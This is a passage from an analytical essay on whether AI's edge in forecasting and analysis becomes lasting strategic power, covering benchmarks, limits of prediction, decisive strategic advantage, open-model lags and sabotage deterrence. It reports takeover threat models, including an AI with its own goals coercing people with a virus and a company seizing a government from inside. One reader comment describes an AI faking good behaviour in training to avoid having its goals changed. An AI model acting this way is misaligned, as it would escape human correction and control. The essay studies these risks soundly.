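Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that wanted to change many minds would have to do it openly, where regulators and customers could object. In this case the missing complement was people's attention, which the chatbot could not get by arguing well.

### Can AI do a researcher's job?

In forecasting questions and policy debates, someone has already chosen the subject. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on work its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch judged the results by the standard it sets for people. In October 2026 the leading models scored 65 per cent on average, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026).

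Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard for employees on any task in November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of standard tests. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

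These weaknesses matter for strategy because a strategist has to decide which questions to ask and which findings are important. The weaknesses may not last long, given how quickly the forecasting gap closed. Work that is 82 per cent right can also still be useful to someone who can spot and fix the errors. For now, the evidence that AI matches or beats experts is strongest where a person has already framed the question.

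### What if everyone asks the same model?

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so combining their judgements cancels out less error than combining those of analysts who work separately. If the errors of any two forecasts have correlation c, averaging m forecasts leaves c + (1 − c)/m of the variance of a single forecast's error. That is 10 per cent for ten independent forecasts and 82 per cent for ten whose errors have a correlation of 0.8. Increasing those ten to a hundred only lowers the figure to 80 per cent. The staff that analyses a hundred photographs a day would therefore lose most of its advantage if copies of one model did the work and all tended to mistake farm carts for tanks.

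The GPT-5 models in the venture tournament seem to have shared many of their errors. Most of their rankings correlated at about 0.7 with the real results. If their errors had been unrelated, the rankings would have correlated with each other at about 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, but they correlated at between 0.80 and 0.97. Some of the excess may reflect luck in the fundraising that no judge could have foreseen. Either way, a second model from the same family would have added little.

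If an organisation relies on copies of one model, an error can appear in every department at once, and the copy checking the work may make the same mistake as the copy that did it. Across an industry, ten banks that use one model may all overrate the same kind of loan. When people make such mistakes independently, the banks that judged correctly can absorb some of the losses.

Shared models also help deceivers. In 1944 the Allies had to wait for decrypted messages to learn whether the Germans believed in Patton's phantom army. An enemy with access to the same model as its target could test false stories in private until it found one the model classified as true.

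Using a variety of models reduces the risk, but it can bring in weaker ones. In the summer Metaculus round, a team of all 274 bots finished 12 points behind the professionals, while a team of the best ten almost matched them. Csaszar and colleagues found that an average of all twenty models did worse than the best one alone. The exception was a pair of strong models from different companies, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini. Combining them raised the correlation from 0.74 to 0.77, though a gain that small could easily be luck.

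## Where does better understanding stop helping?

Combining varied models can cancel out some mistakes, but it cannot supply information that was unavailable to all of them. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, an essay for AI Impacts, Heninger and Johnson (2023) give two reasons why an unlimited intellect might do a task little better than people. The task may be so easy that people already do it almost perfectly, like noughts and crosses, or so hard that nobody can do it well. They argue that some predictions about the future are too hard for anyone.

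### Errors that keep doubling

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast starts at e, doubles every day, and makes the forecast useless once it reaches E. The forecast then lasts log₂(E/e) days. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more accurately adds only log₂(1,000), or about ten, days, and each further thousandfold improvement adds the same amount.

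The weather is the classic example of a system we can predict only up to a point. After about ten days, simulations of the atmosphere do worse than a guess from local climate records, according to Heninger and Johnson. Better instruments can extend that limit a little, but they can never remove all the error, because quantum physics rules out perfect measurement.

Much about chaotic systems is still predictable. Nobody can say in June whether it will rain in London on Christmas Day, but December will almost certainly be colder than June. Heninger and Johnson note that the statistics of simple chaotic systems are often predictable even when individual events are not. In more complicated systems, the statistics can also shift unpredictably.

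Strategic questions are most like long-range weather when they depend on a chain of small events. No analyst could have known a month before Midway that McClusky would sight a lone Japanese destroyer as his fuel ran low. The exact week in which protests bring down a government probably depends on such a chain too. Other questions depend on things that change slowly or average out. Anyone who knew in 1942 that American shipyards were building thirteen more carriers could predict that the balance at sea would shift, and an insurer can estimate how many houses will burn down without knowing which.

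Nobody has proved that politics or war is chaotic in the mathematical sense. Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons can behave chaotically, but it is still partly an open question whether this makes a whole person unpredictable. They think some important parts of human behaviour are likely to be unpredictable. This would make it harder to control a particular person for years, but would matter less to someone who only needs to persuade the average listener.

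#### Acting without a forecast

Even when everyone's forecasts are limited, one rival can forecast much further ahead than another. If one navy can forecast five days ahead and its enemy has measurements a thousand times more accurate, the enemy can forecast fifteen. The Medallion fund is the best evidence that even a tiny edge can be enough, but it relied on vast numbers of trades. A government with the same edge that decides only once whether to go to war might do little better than chance.

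In the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, a commenter says that a sensible user would ask an AI for plans "that do not rely on predicting unpredictable things". One such plan is to correct errors quickly. If a ship is a metre off course and the error doubles daily, it will be about a kilometre off after ten days. But if the navigator brings the error back to a metre every day, it never exceeds two metres.

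Hedging can also make a forecast less valuable. The forecaster in the plant example raised the firm's average profit from $25 million to $45 million. If the firm can also build a flexible plant that earns $70 million in a boom and $10 million in a slump, it can average $40 million without a forecast. With the forecaster, it can still average at most $45 million, so his advice is now worth $5 million instead of $20 million.

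Navigators and insurers rely on fast correction and hedging every day, so there is little doubt that these methods work. But they also help rivals that understand the environment less well. A rival can build a flexible factory too, so hedging makes unpredictability less of a problem but also reduces the value of a lead in understanding. Fast correction has the same effect unless the leader also notices its errors sooner than its rivals notice theirs.

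An actor can also shape events it could not have predicted. The CIA and West Germany's BND owned Crypto AG, the company that made Iran's cipher machines, so they did not have to guess whether they could break the next one. This is strong evidence that shaping events can work for decades, though it took money and the trust of Crypto's customers as well as insight.

### Facts that analysis cannot supply

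Heninger and Johnson warn against trusting a theory in conditions where no one has tested it. Suppose a ferry captain has years of records at a fare of $4 and wants to know how many people would pay $6. However clever she is, she can't get the answer from those records, so she has to charge $6 for a while and count the passengers.

If the number of passengers typically varies by 50 from day to day, she needs 25 days to estimate the average to within about 10, because 50/√25 = 10. If she works out that the weather explains three-quarters of the variance and allows for it, she still has to run the experiment, but about six days are enough.

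Some facts can't be discovered because they don't exist yet. In the summer of 1978, no spy could have found out the date the Shah would leave Iran, because nobody had decided it.

Other questions take years to resolve, which makes it hard to find out who is good at predicting the answers. Alexander asked two AI forecasting systems how likely it was that the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. One gave 7 per cent, the other gave 8.8, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10. These forecasts are close, but all three could be making the same mistake, and nobody can check until 2040.

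### When people react to a forecast

A forecast can also change what it describes. Suppose 900 cars would cross a bridge on a holiday morning without a forecast, but one driver stays home for every two cars a radio station predicts. If the station predicts 900 cars, only 450 will come. If it predicts 600, 300 drivers will stay home and the other 600 will come, as predicted. A forecaster who understands how drivers react can therefore allow for this effect.

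An opponent is harder to predict because he gains by proving the forecast wrong. If the night guard hears that the burglar expects him at the north warehouse, he will go to the south one. The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) that a significantly more intelligent player could predict its opponent's strategy and also have moves the opponent doesn't know about. But he accepts that it could not predict random choices.

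Markets react too. The founder whose AI made $2 million on Kalshi told Alexander that the AI could not do it again, because it had already taken the easy money there and other people with similar AIs were starting to compete with it.

### A correct plan still takes time

Suppose opening a new ferry terminal takes 100 weeks: 10 for analysis, 30 for permits, 50 for construction, and 10 to hire and train the crews. If AI made the analysis instant, the terminal would open after 90 weeks, only 10 per cent sooner.

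Better analysis could still save much more time by preventing mistakes. If half of all terminals turn out to be in the wrong place and the firm has to start again each time, getting one that works takes 200 weeks on average. Instant analysis of the same quality cuts this to 180. If better analysis also raises the share of correct sites to four in five, the average falls to about 113 weeks (90 ÷ 0.8).

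Even correct and important knowledge can go unused for years. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Barak gives the example of MD5, a method for checking that nobody has tampered with a file. Experts knew about its weaknesses in 1996 and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020.

Sometimes the missing ingredient is physical, as it was when Venice lacked the force to defend Cyprus. Barak points out that cyberattacks are commonplace, while attacks with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons are very rare. He attributes the difference partly to the need to get materials, make the weapon and deliver it without anyone noticing. (Fewer people may want to carry out such an attack, too.)

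A plan also needs the consent of whoever is in charge. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, written by someone who advises decision-makers about the future for a living, argues that making forecasts faster and more accurate will not make them useful to such people, because decisions depend on an unconscious sense of what is relevant, which forecasts barely affect. The White House's continued support for the Shah in 1978 may be an example.

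#### Can AI remove the other bottlenecks?

AI might speed up other steps besides the analysis. If it also halved the time for permits, hiring and training, by preparing the paperwork and teaching the crews, the terminal would take 70 weeks instead of 90. Construction would take 50 of those weeks, so further progress would depend mostly on building faster.

Maven let a few soldiers do the work of a large targeting staff, which is good evidence that AI can remove office-work bottlenecks. But a shortage of analysts was not the main obstacle to victory in the war with Iran.

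The evidence is weaker for bottlenecks that involve factories, soldiers or public consent. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write that AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years. They complain that people often end the discussion there instead of asking whether simulations or different rules could make trials faster. They propose a direction for research, but have not yet shown that trials can become much shorter.

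### Does long-term planning gain less from intelligence?

These limits matter more the further ahead a plan reaches. Barak and Edelman argued from this in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022) that AI would make a much better engineer than chief executive.

A goal can be called short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as they can with a bridge design or a scientific paper. A company's strategy for the next decade is long-term, because nobody can judge it with confidence until the company has carried it out. As the horizon lengthens, sophisticated forecasts lose their advantage over simple rules of thumb, so extra intelligence helps less.

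Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms, one entirely AI and the other with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers. Both can use AI for every short-term task, so the all-AI firm can pull ahead only through better long-term strategy, where Barak and Edelman expect it to have little or no advantage. Its board might also have to follow plans that board members could not check, like a chess player whose computer recommends sacrificing the queen and can justify the move only with an enormous tree of possible moves.

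Long plans are also harder to learn from. If each step has a 10 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, a learner will complete a 10-step plan 35 per cent of the time but a 50-step plan only 0.5 per cent of the time, and so will rarely find out what works. A company also cannot return to an earlier position and try something else, as a chess program can.

Barak and Edelman's evidence about people is weaker. On the Swedish army's entrance test, where the average score was about 5, chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7, members of parliament 6.4 and doctors 7.4. Barak and Edelman reason that if processing information were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1 per cent. But the scale stopped at 9, about two standard deviations above the average, so no profession's average could have reached that level. The scores also reflect whom companies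 appoint, not how well a company would do under a cleverer leader. And heads of large firms did score higher than heads of small ones, who averaged 5.8.

A reader replied that an AI needs only one long-term strategy that people can't match, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out every such strategy. The logic is fair, but it gives no reason to think such a strategy exists. Another reader, commenting on the Alignment Forum's copy of *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, objected that the essay neglects dangers that don't depend on AI being better at long-term planning. For example, an AI could behave well in training to stop its developers from changing its goals.

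#### Has Barak changed his mind?

Barak now rates AI's planning more highly. In 2026 he described an OpenAI model that had refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. The summary of its reasoning ran to 125 pages, and he wrote that the model could clearly "conceive and execute long-term plans". The 2022 essay accepted that such a system might exist and denied only that it would have much of an advantage, so the two are consistent. By the essay's definition, a mathematical proof is also a short-term goal, because other people can check it as soon as it is finished. Barak's remark about predicting an opponent's strategy is harder to reconcile with the essay's doubts about the value of elaborate plans of moves and countermoves.

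A direct test would measure whether AI's advantage over people shrinks as forecasts reach further ahead. Alexander notes that there is less data on superforecasters' long-term predictions than on their predictions about the next year's elections and wars. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. That fits half of Barak and Edelman's argument, but a task can be open-ended without being long-term.

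### Is power what matters?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two of the three writers on clinical trials, argue more broadly that the main concern should be power rather than intelligence. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but far more power, because of better knowledge, tools and technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to add to those tools, and they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have its help.

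"AI as Normal Technology" accepts that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely. But a capable system does not automatically gain power, so the paper recommends concentrating on keeping capable systems from gaining it, for example by giving each system only the access it needs. It argues that superhuman speed matters in only a few real-world tasks, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, where a narrow automatic tool can do the fast part while people control the rest.

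This is a good argument against treating a lead in understanding as if it were already a strategic position. Narayanan and Kapoor list improved knowledge among the sources of human power, so the argument does not show that understanding is unimportant. It also depends on people having AI's help, so an army without good AI might still lose to one that has it.

#### Two predictions

Narayanan and Kapoor made two testable predictions. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They thought that in both areas people were already close to the limit set by chance.

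The forecasting prediction has held so far because the best AI systems have only roughly matched the best people, though they may soon overtake them. Wilson found that the bots' small gain on the professionals between spring and summer 2026 could easily be chance (p = 0.784), so it does not show whether progress has stopped. Alexander, who generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, has not found a decisive refutation of this prediction and expects a clear answer within two years. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay on LessWrong, says both predictions are likely to fail.

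AI has already beaten elite debaters and professional fundraisers at persuasion by wide margins, which suggests people were not as close to the limit as Narayanan and Kapoor thought. Their actual prediction is still untested. They said in advance that small donations to charity would not count, because people often make them voluntarily. For a proper test, researchers would have to try to persuade people to do themselves real harm, which few ethics committees would allow.

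Neither result has led them to abandon the main argument. They restated it in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), and in November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues still expected the speed of human and organisational change to limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities do. They now plan to test regularly whether AI can automate AI research, since such automation could greatly speed up progress. In their first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected papers written by leading AI agents.

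## Would one actor keep the advantage, or would rivals catch up?

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that a capable AI system does not automatically gain power. Bostrom asked what would happen if one did and nobody could take the power back. He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the superiority this would require. He thought an actor with this advantage might form a "singleton", a single agency able to settle all the world's major coordination problems. A singleton would have no rivals left to copy or react to it, so its advantage could be permanent.

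### When would a few months be enough?

*Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014), a summary of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, reports that leading technology projects have typically been a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. The value of such a lead depends on how fast the technology improves. If two AI projects improve at the same steady rate and one is three months ahead, the gap in capability between them is larger when that rate is faster.

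| Ability doubles every | Leader's ability, compared with its rival's |
|---|---|
| Year | 1.2 times |
| Month | 8 times |
| Week | About 8,000 times |

Bostrom took seriously the possibility that AI would go from roughly human level to far beyond it in days or weeks. If that happened, a rival just behind the leader might still be far too weak to compete when the leader reached superintelligence.

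An actor able to dominate the world might choose not to. In the first years of the Cold War, only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and some senior officers wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it caught up. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Govind Pimpale quotes President Eisenhower's objection: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." Pimpale therefore calls an advantage decisive only if its holder might plausibly use it. Bostrom treated having such an advantage and using it as separate questions, but thought a superintelligent AI would be more likely to use one than a group of people would, partly because people avoid large risks.

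The American advantage may not have been decisive anyway. A commenter under Grace's summary points out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few cities might not have defeated it.

In a reply to Grace's post, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote that new technologies usually spread because a small group does research more slowly than the rest of the world and earns more by selling its invention than by hiding it. He thought a team with a budget of $1 billion would need to become something like 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everyone else, giving it the equivalent of $10 trillion a year.

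The leading companies are no longer that small. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by August 2026. From there, a company would need to become only about 150 times more productive to reach $10 trillion. That is still an enormous jump, but much smaller than the one Christiano had in mind.

### Could it happen without a sudden jump?

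Kokotajlo (2019) argued in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that one actor could keep the advantage. He assumed that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He reckoned that since the Industrial Revolution, a country 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860. A lead of 3 years should therefore be enough if progress were 10 times faster, and about 4 months if it were 100 times faster.

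Kokotajlo also thought a project could get that far ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. Every project can use published ideas, but only the leader can use the ideas it keeps secret, so the leader knows more than any single rival even if the rivals together discover far more. He put the chance that some project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage this way at 30 per cent or more.

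A few months later he realized, as he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, that he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. Suppose the leader has 90 secret ideas and its rivals discover 30 a year, which puts it three years ahead. If everyone starts working ten times faster, the rivals discover 300 ideas a year, and the same 90 ideas give the leader a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, it would need 900 secret ideas. At the old speed, 900 ideas would have been a 30-year lead, and faster progress has not made a lead of that size any easier to get.

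A leader that discovers most of its ideas itself can still pull away, but if 90 per cent of its progress comes from public research, its rivals speed up almost as much as it does. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, though he still thought a decisive advantage was possible. He guessed that a company doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get one. He also reported that Christiano found the idea plausible for a major world power, but not for a company.

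Kokotajlo, though, expected the company to take over the American government from inside, through lobbying, activism and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than go to war with it. That is closer to what Cortés did in Mexico, and it requires much less than overpowering everyone.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

Tom Davidson examined a peaceful route in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Economies have recently grown at fairly steady rates, so if two countries grow equally fast, their relative size never changes. Davidson argues that AI able to do all mental and physical work would change this. More output would pay for more robots and chips, which would do more work and produce more output, so growth would keep speeding up. (He notes that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.)

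In his simplest model, a country's output after t years is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is its output at the start and k is a constant. The growth rate is then kY, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose one trading bloc starts with 60 per cent of world output and grows by 6 per cent a year, while the rest of the world starts with 40 per cent and grows by 4 per cent.

| Year | Bloc's output | Everyone else's | Bloc's share |
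|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 15 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 16.5 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The formula gives infinite output soon after that, so it must break down at some point. Davidson's argument only needs growth to continue until the economy doubles every couple of years or faster, and he thinks it could plausibly double in weeks eventually.

In the model, the largest actor has the advantage, and which actor is largest depends on who trades with whom. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If the countries that produce the other three-quarters traded among themselves, they would outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore has to start with more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

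Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. Davidson thinks the United States might make a similar gain by leading in AI, which he estimates would take its share to about 70 per cent. The American share is already about a quarter, so it cannot grow eightfold, but if the ratio of American output to everyone else's did, rising from 1:3 to 8:3, the share would be 73 per cent. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

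#### What could stop it?

No country makes everything it needs, and cutting off trade would be expensive. An isolated United States would have to rediscover how to make the Dutch company ASML's chip-making machines. Davidson doesn't think this would end a leader's advantage. If isolation cut everyone's output by two-thirds, a bloc with more than half of the world's output would still have more than half, and its fast growth would soon make up the loss.

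Davidson worries more about copying, because followers can adopt what the leader had to invent. In his example, American AI systems tell workers in Germany how to use existing German factories to build better robots. The American companies profit, but the robots and the experience of making them are in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid many profitable sales. He concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely be done by a coalition, led by the United States, that extends existing controls on exports of AI chips to authoritarian countries.

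A coalition that pulled ahead could also split. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25. Partners who foresee this may prefer not to leave anyone behind in the first place. A shared ideology or binding commitments could hold the coalition together, and a single country has a government to stop its regions from breaking away.

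A temporary lead could become permanent in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country far ahead could claim most of the rest and keep it even after others had learned everything it knew. But other countries would recognize the significance of those claims, and Davidson leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output could take much more than 60 per cent of the new resources.

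He also considers whether a single company could outgrow the world. It might start with $1 trillion of robots and factories, while the rest of the world has about $400 trillion of physical capital. If the company's capital doubled every month, it would reach $512 trillion after nine months. He originally expected capital to take about a year to double soon after human-level AI arrived, which would be far too slow for one company to outgrow the world, but he later wrote that faster doubling was more plausible than he had thought.

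Davidson calls his conclusions tentative, and they leave out war and other countries' attempts to intervene. His is the most complete economic account of how a lead in AI could become permanent. It depends on self-reinforcing growth of a kind no modern economy has yet shown, and on a government turning down a great deal of trade.

### How do rivals catch up?

The quickest way to share in a rival's lead is to buy access to its product. Anyone can pay Anthropic to use Claude Fable 5.2, so Anthropic's lead in building models need not put its customers ahead of OpenAI's customers, who can buy access too. But the seller can raise the price or cut the buyer off.

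Buyers can also train their own models on the answers they pay for. Sometimes an announcement alone helps rivals catch up. In 2024 OpenAI published a graph showing that its o1 model did better when it used more computing power on a question, and Davidson says the graph alone made similar systems much easier to reproduce. A few months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which copied and improved on American training techniques.

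Rivals can also get secrets through spies. Kokotajlo told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI companies think the Chinese government has probably already penetrated those companies. This claim is second-hand and doesn't establish what, if anything, was taken. Even with a stolen design, a rival can take years to catch up. The Soviet Union had spies inside the American atomic bomb project and still needed four more years to build its own bomb.

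Leaks might become rarer once AI systems replace human researchers. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that no human will then know the important secrets, so there will be nobody to bribe. The reader thinks even a small nation could then outgrow the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. However, an AI system's knowledge is stored in files, and anyone who steals them gets all of it at once, whereas East Germany's spies could never steal an engineer's experience that way.

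#### How long do leads last in 2026?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It scored a record 174 on Epoch AI's index of standard tests, five points above the previous best, according to the group's 11 November newsletter. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so five points is a little over four months of progress. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Claude Fable 5.2.

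OpenAI can't have copied Fable 5.2 in eight days. It must have been developing its own model for months, so the tie is evidence that the two companies were at nearly the same level all along.

Small gaps on the index may mean little. Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, while Mantell and Stewart (2026) give it 166 in *The Epoch Brief*. Which model leads also depends on what is tested. Lee found GPT-6 Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind in software engineering. In late November, Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own test of commercially valuable work, while Fable 5.2 led an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

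Once an open-weight model has an ability, nobody can withhold it, because anyone can download and run the model. Three sources estimate how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took the best open model's score on 3 December and looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached it. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, made a similar comparison for hacking and computer security. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated the delay from the length of the tasks models can complete.

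| Comparison | How far behind |
|---|---|
| Best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro (Raschka) | 93 days |
| Best American open model, Amazon Ergo (Raschka) | 177 days |
| Best open model for cybersecurity, China's GLM-5.3 (Barry) | 6–7 months |
| Length of task completed (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |

The delay between closed models and open ones isn't clearly shrinking. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130, Kimi K3 was 95 and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64. But Mozilla, which campaigns for open software, estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

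At the current pace, a public lead over other companies lasts weeks or months, and a lead over everyone lasts about three to seven months. This is strong evidence that no company has so far turned a better model into a lasting lead in models. It is weaker evidence about Bostrom's scenario, because three to seven months is about the lead he had in mind, and if AI began to improve several times faster, the same delay would leave rivals much further behind.

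### What do public rankings miss?

#### Unreleased models

A ranking can include only models that outsiders can test. Raschka points out that companies may have reached their scores earlier in private. If the leading company finished a model three months before releasing it, and the best open model trailed the release by 93 days, the true gap would be about six months.

Claude Mythos Preview is an example of a selective release. In April 2026 Anthropic said the model was so much better at hacking that it would not offer it to the public. It gave chosen organizations access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix weaknesses in their own software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence, found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear that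 the model was much better at finding flaws in practice.

Organizations outside the programme could not buy the same help. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, so their disadvantage in access lasted about two months. But a company that had used those months to repair its software kept the repairs. Like the ferry captain with his lease, it had used a temporary lead to gain a position it could keep, though here Anthropic chose who would get the chance.

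#### Restricted versions

Fable 5 also came with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, this happened on about 8 per cent of tasks when Artificial Analysis tested it. Independent testers could not examine Claude Mythos 5, its restricted counterpart. A public score can therefore understate the capabilities available to the developer and its chosen partners.

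#### Computing power

Rankings compare single models, but a developer can run as many copies as it has chips for. If two staffs in the earlier photograph example used identical models, they would tie in any ranking. But if one had ten times as many chips, it could analyse ten times as many photographs, and its lowest error would be about a third of the other's, as long as the mistakes were independent.

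More chips also let a developer run more experiments, which helps it build its next model. Davidson suggests that a company with a brief lead might attract enough investment to buy most of the world's AI chips, an advantage that would be much harder to copy than a training method. Downloading an open model doesn't give a country the data centres either.

### What if everyone can see equally far?

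If good foresight becomes cheap and common, advantage should move to the assets that complement it, as Csaszar and colleagues expect. In the motorway example, if every developer could buy the forecast for a few dollars, it would benefit whoever already owned the land.

Cheap forecasts may not make rivals more equal either. Suppose the firm that grew 46 per cent larger than its rival by understanding the market better, and the rival itself, could now both buy the same forecast for almost nothing. The forecast would speed up both firms' growth equally, so the larger firm would stay 46 per cent larger. The smaller firm would still be better off than when only its rival could afford the forecast.

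Whether foresight becomes common depends on the market for AI. Cloutier and colleagues describe investors' fear that cheap open models will turn AI into a commodity, which would hurt the leading companies' profits but help nearly everyone who competes by using their products. They judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. But an actor that can afford the best model, or has exclusive access to it, keeps an advantage on questions where that model is still clearly better.

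### Can everyone steal the winning strategy?

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Paul Christiano considered an extreme case of equal foresight, in which AI systems with their own goals control 1 per cent of the world's resources and people control the other 99 per cent. People could divide into 99 groups, each with the same resources as the AI systems, and copy whatever the AI systems do to gain influence. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much influence as the AI systems, so people should keep 99 per cent of it.

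The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from mathematics. In games such as Hex, the player who moves first can always do at least as well as her opponent, because if the opponent had a winning strategy, she could use it herself. Christiano's version is about "flexible influence", meaning resources such as money, land and computers that are useful for almost any goal. If the assumption holds, no strategy lets a small actor overtake a large one, so only someone who already has most of the resources can gain a decisive strategic advantage.

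Christiano did not think the assumption was exactly true, and much of his post is about how it might fail. The most important way is that people may be unable to build AI systems that reliably serve them. An AI system with its own goals can use all its ability to pursue them, while people have to use a weaker system or risk handing control to one they can't trust.

People are also physically fragile. If an AI system can threaten to release a deadly virus, people can't restore the balance by making the same threat, because the virus kills only people. Many people care more about living well now than about who controls resources in a century, so they may spend their share while an AI system saves. Christiano also worried that people might hand their resources to an AI system because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

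The argument also assumes that whatever one side gains, the other loses. A made-up example shows why this matters. Two equally strong governments want to rule an island. Either can start a war, which has a 40 per cent chance of ruining the island and otherwise makes the attacker the ruler. If neither attacks, a coin toss decides who rules. The moderate government values its own rule at 100, its rival's at 70 and ruin at 0. The ruthless one values its own rule at 100 and everything else at 0.

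The ruthless government values war at 60 and the coin toss at 50, so it prefers war. The moderate government knows this. It can expect 0.6 × 70 = 42 if it waits for the attack, or 60 if it copies the ruthless strategy and attacks first. If it gives up the island, it gets 70. It therefore surrenders, although it has just as many soldiers and understands the situation perfectly.

Strategy-stealing is a useful starting point because anyone who predicts a takeover by a small actor must explain what the larger actors could not copy. One possible answer is Kokotajlo's secret ideas. Another comes from Davidson's model, in which the advantage of size grows by itself. In 2026 companies copy each other's methods for building and selling AI within months, but nobody has yet had to copy a strategy for taking over a country.

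### Would rivals wait to be overtaken?

A country that expects to lose the race can also try to sabotage the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that because a large enough lead in AI could be decisive, rivals would sabotage any project that came close to one, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing its data centres. If every government expects this, none has much reason to seek such a lead. They call this form of deterrence "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

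Pimpale agrees that today's AI projects are quite vulnerable to both kinds of attack. But a threat to sabotage works only if the rival can see what is happening in time and is confident that an attack would succeed.

Suppose a government would lose 100 if a leading rival's project gave that rival a decisive advantage, and would lose 10 through retaliation and reduced trade if it attacked the project. If attacks succeed half the time, attacking is worthwhile once the government puts the chance of a decisive advantage above 20 per cent (0.2 × 0.5 × 100 = 10). If the leader protects its data centres so well that only one attack in ten would succeed, attacking is never worthwhile. The leader therefore has good reason to harden or hide its projects, and the government has good reason to attack before that happens.

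A government could also easily be wrong about the 20 per cent. Nuclear deterrence depends on events that are hard to miss, such as a missile launch, but AI has improved gradually from one model to the next, and nobody knows which model would be decisive. A government might bomb a project that was no threat, or keep waiting for a clearer sign of danger. The American analysts who expected the Shah to survive in 1978 had the same trouble, because each new protest looked too small to change their minds.

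Even a successful attack may only delay a rival. Hackers can ruin a training run, but the researchers still know how to start another. Sabotage therefore makes most sense for a country that expects to catch up during the delay or hopes to negotiate a treaty.

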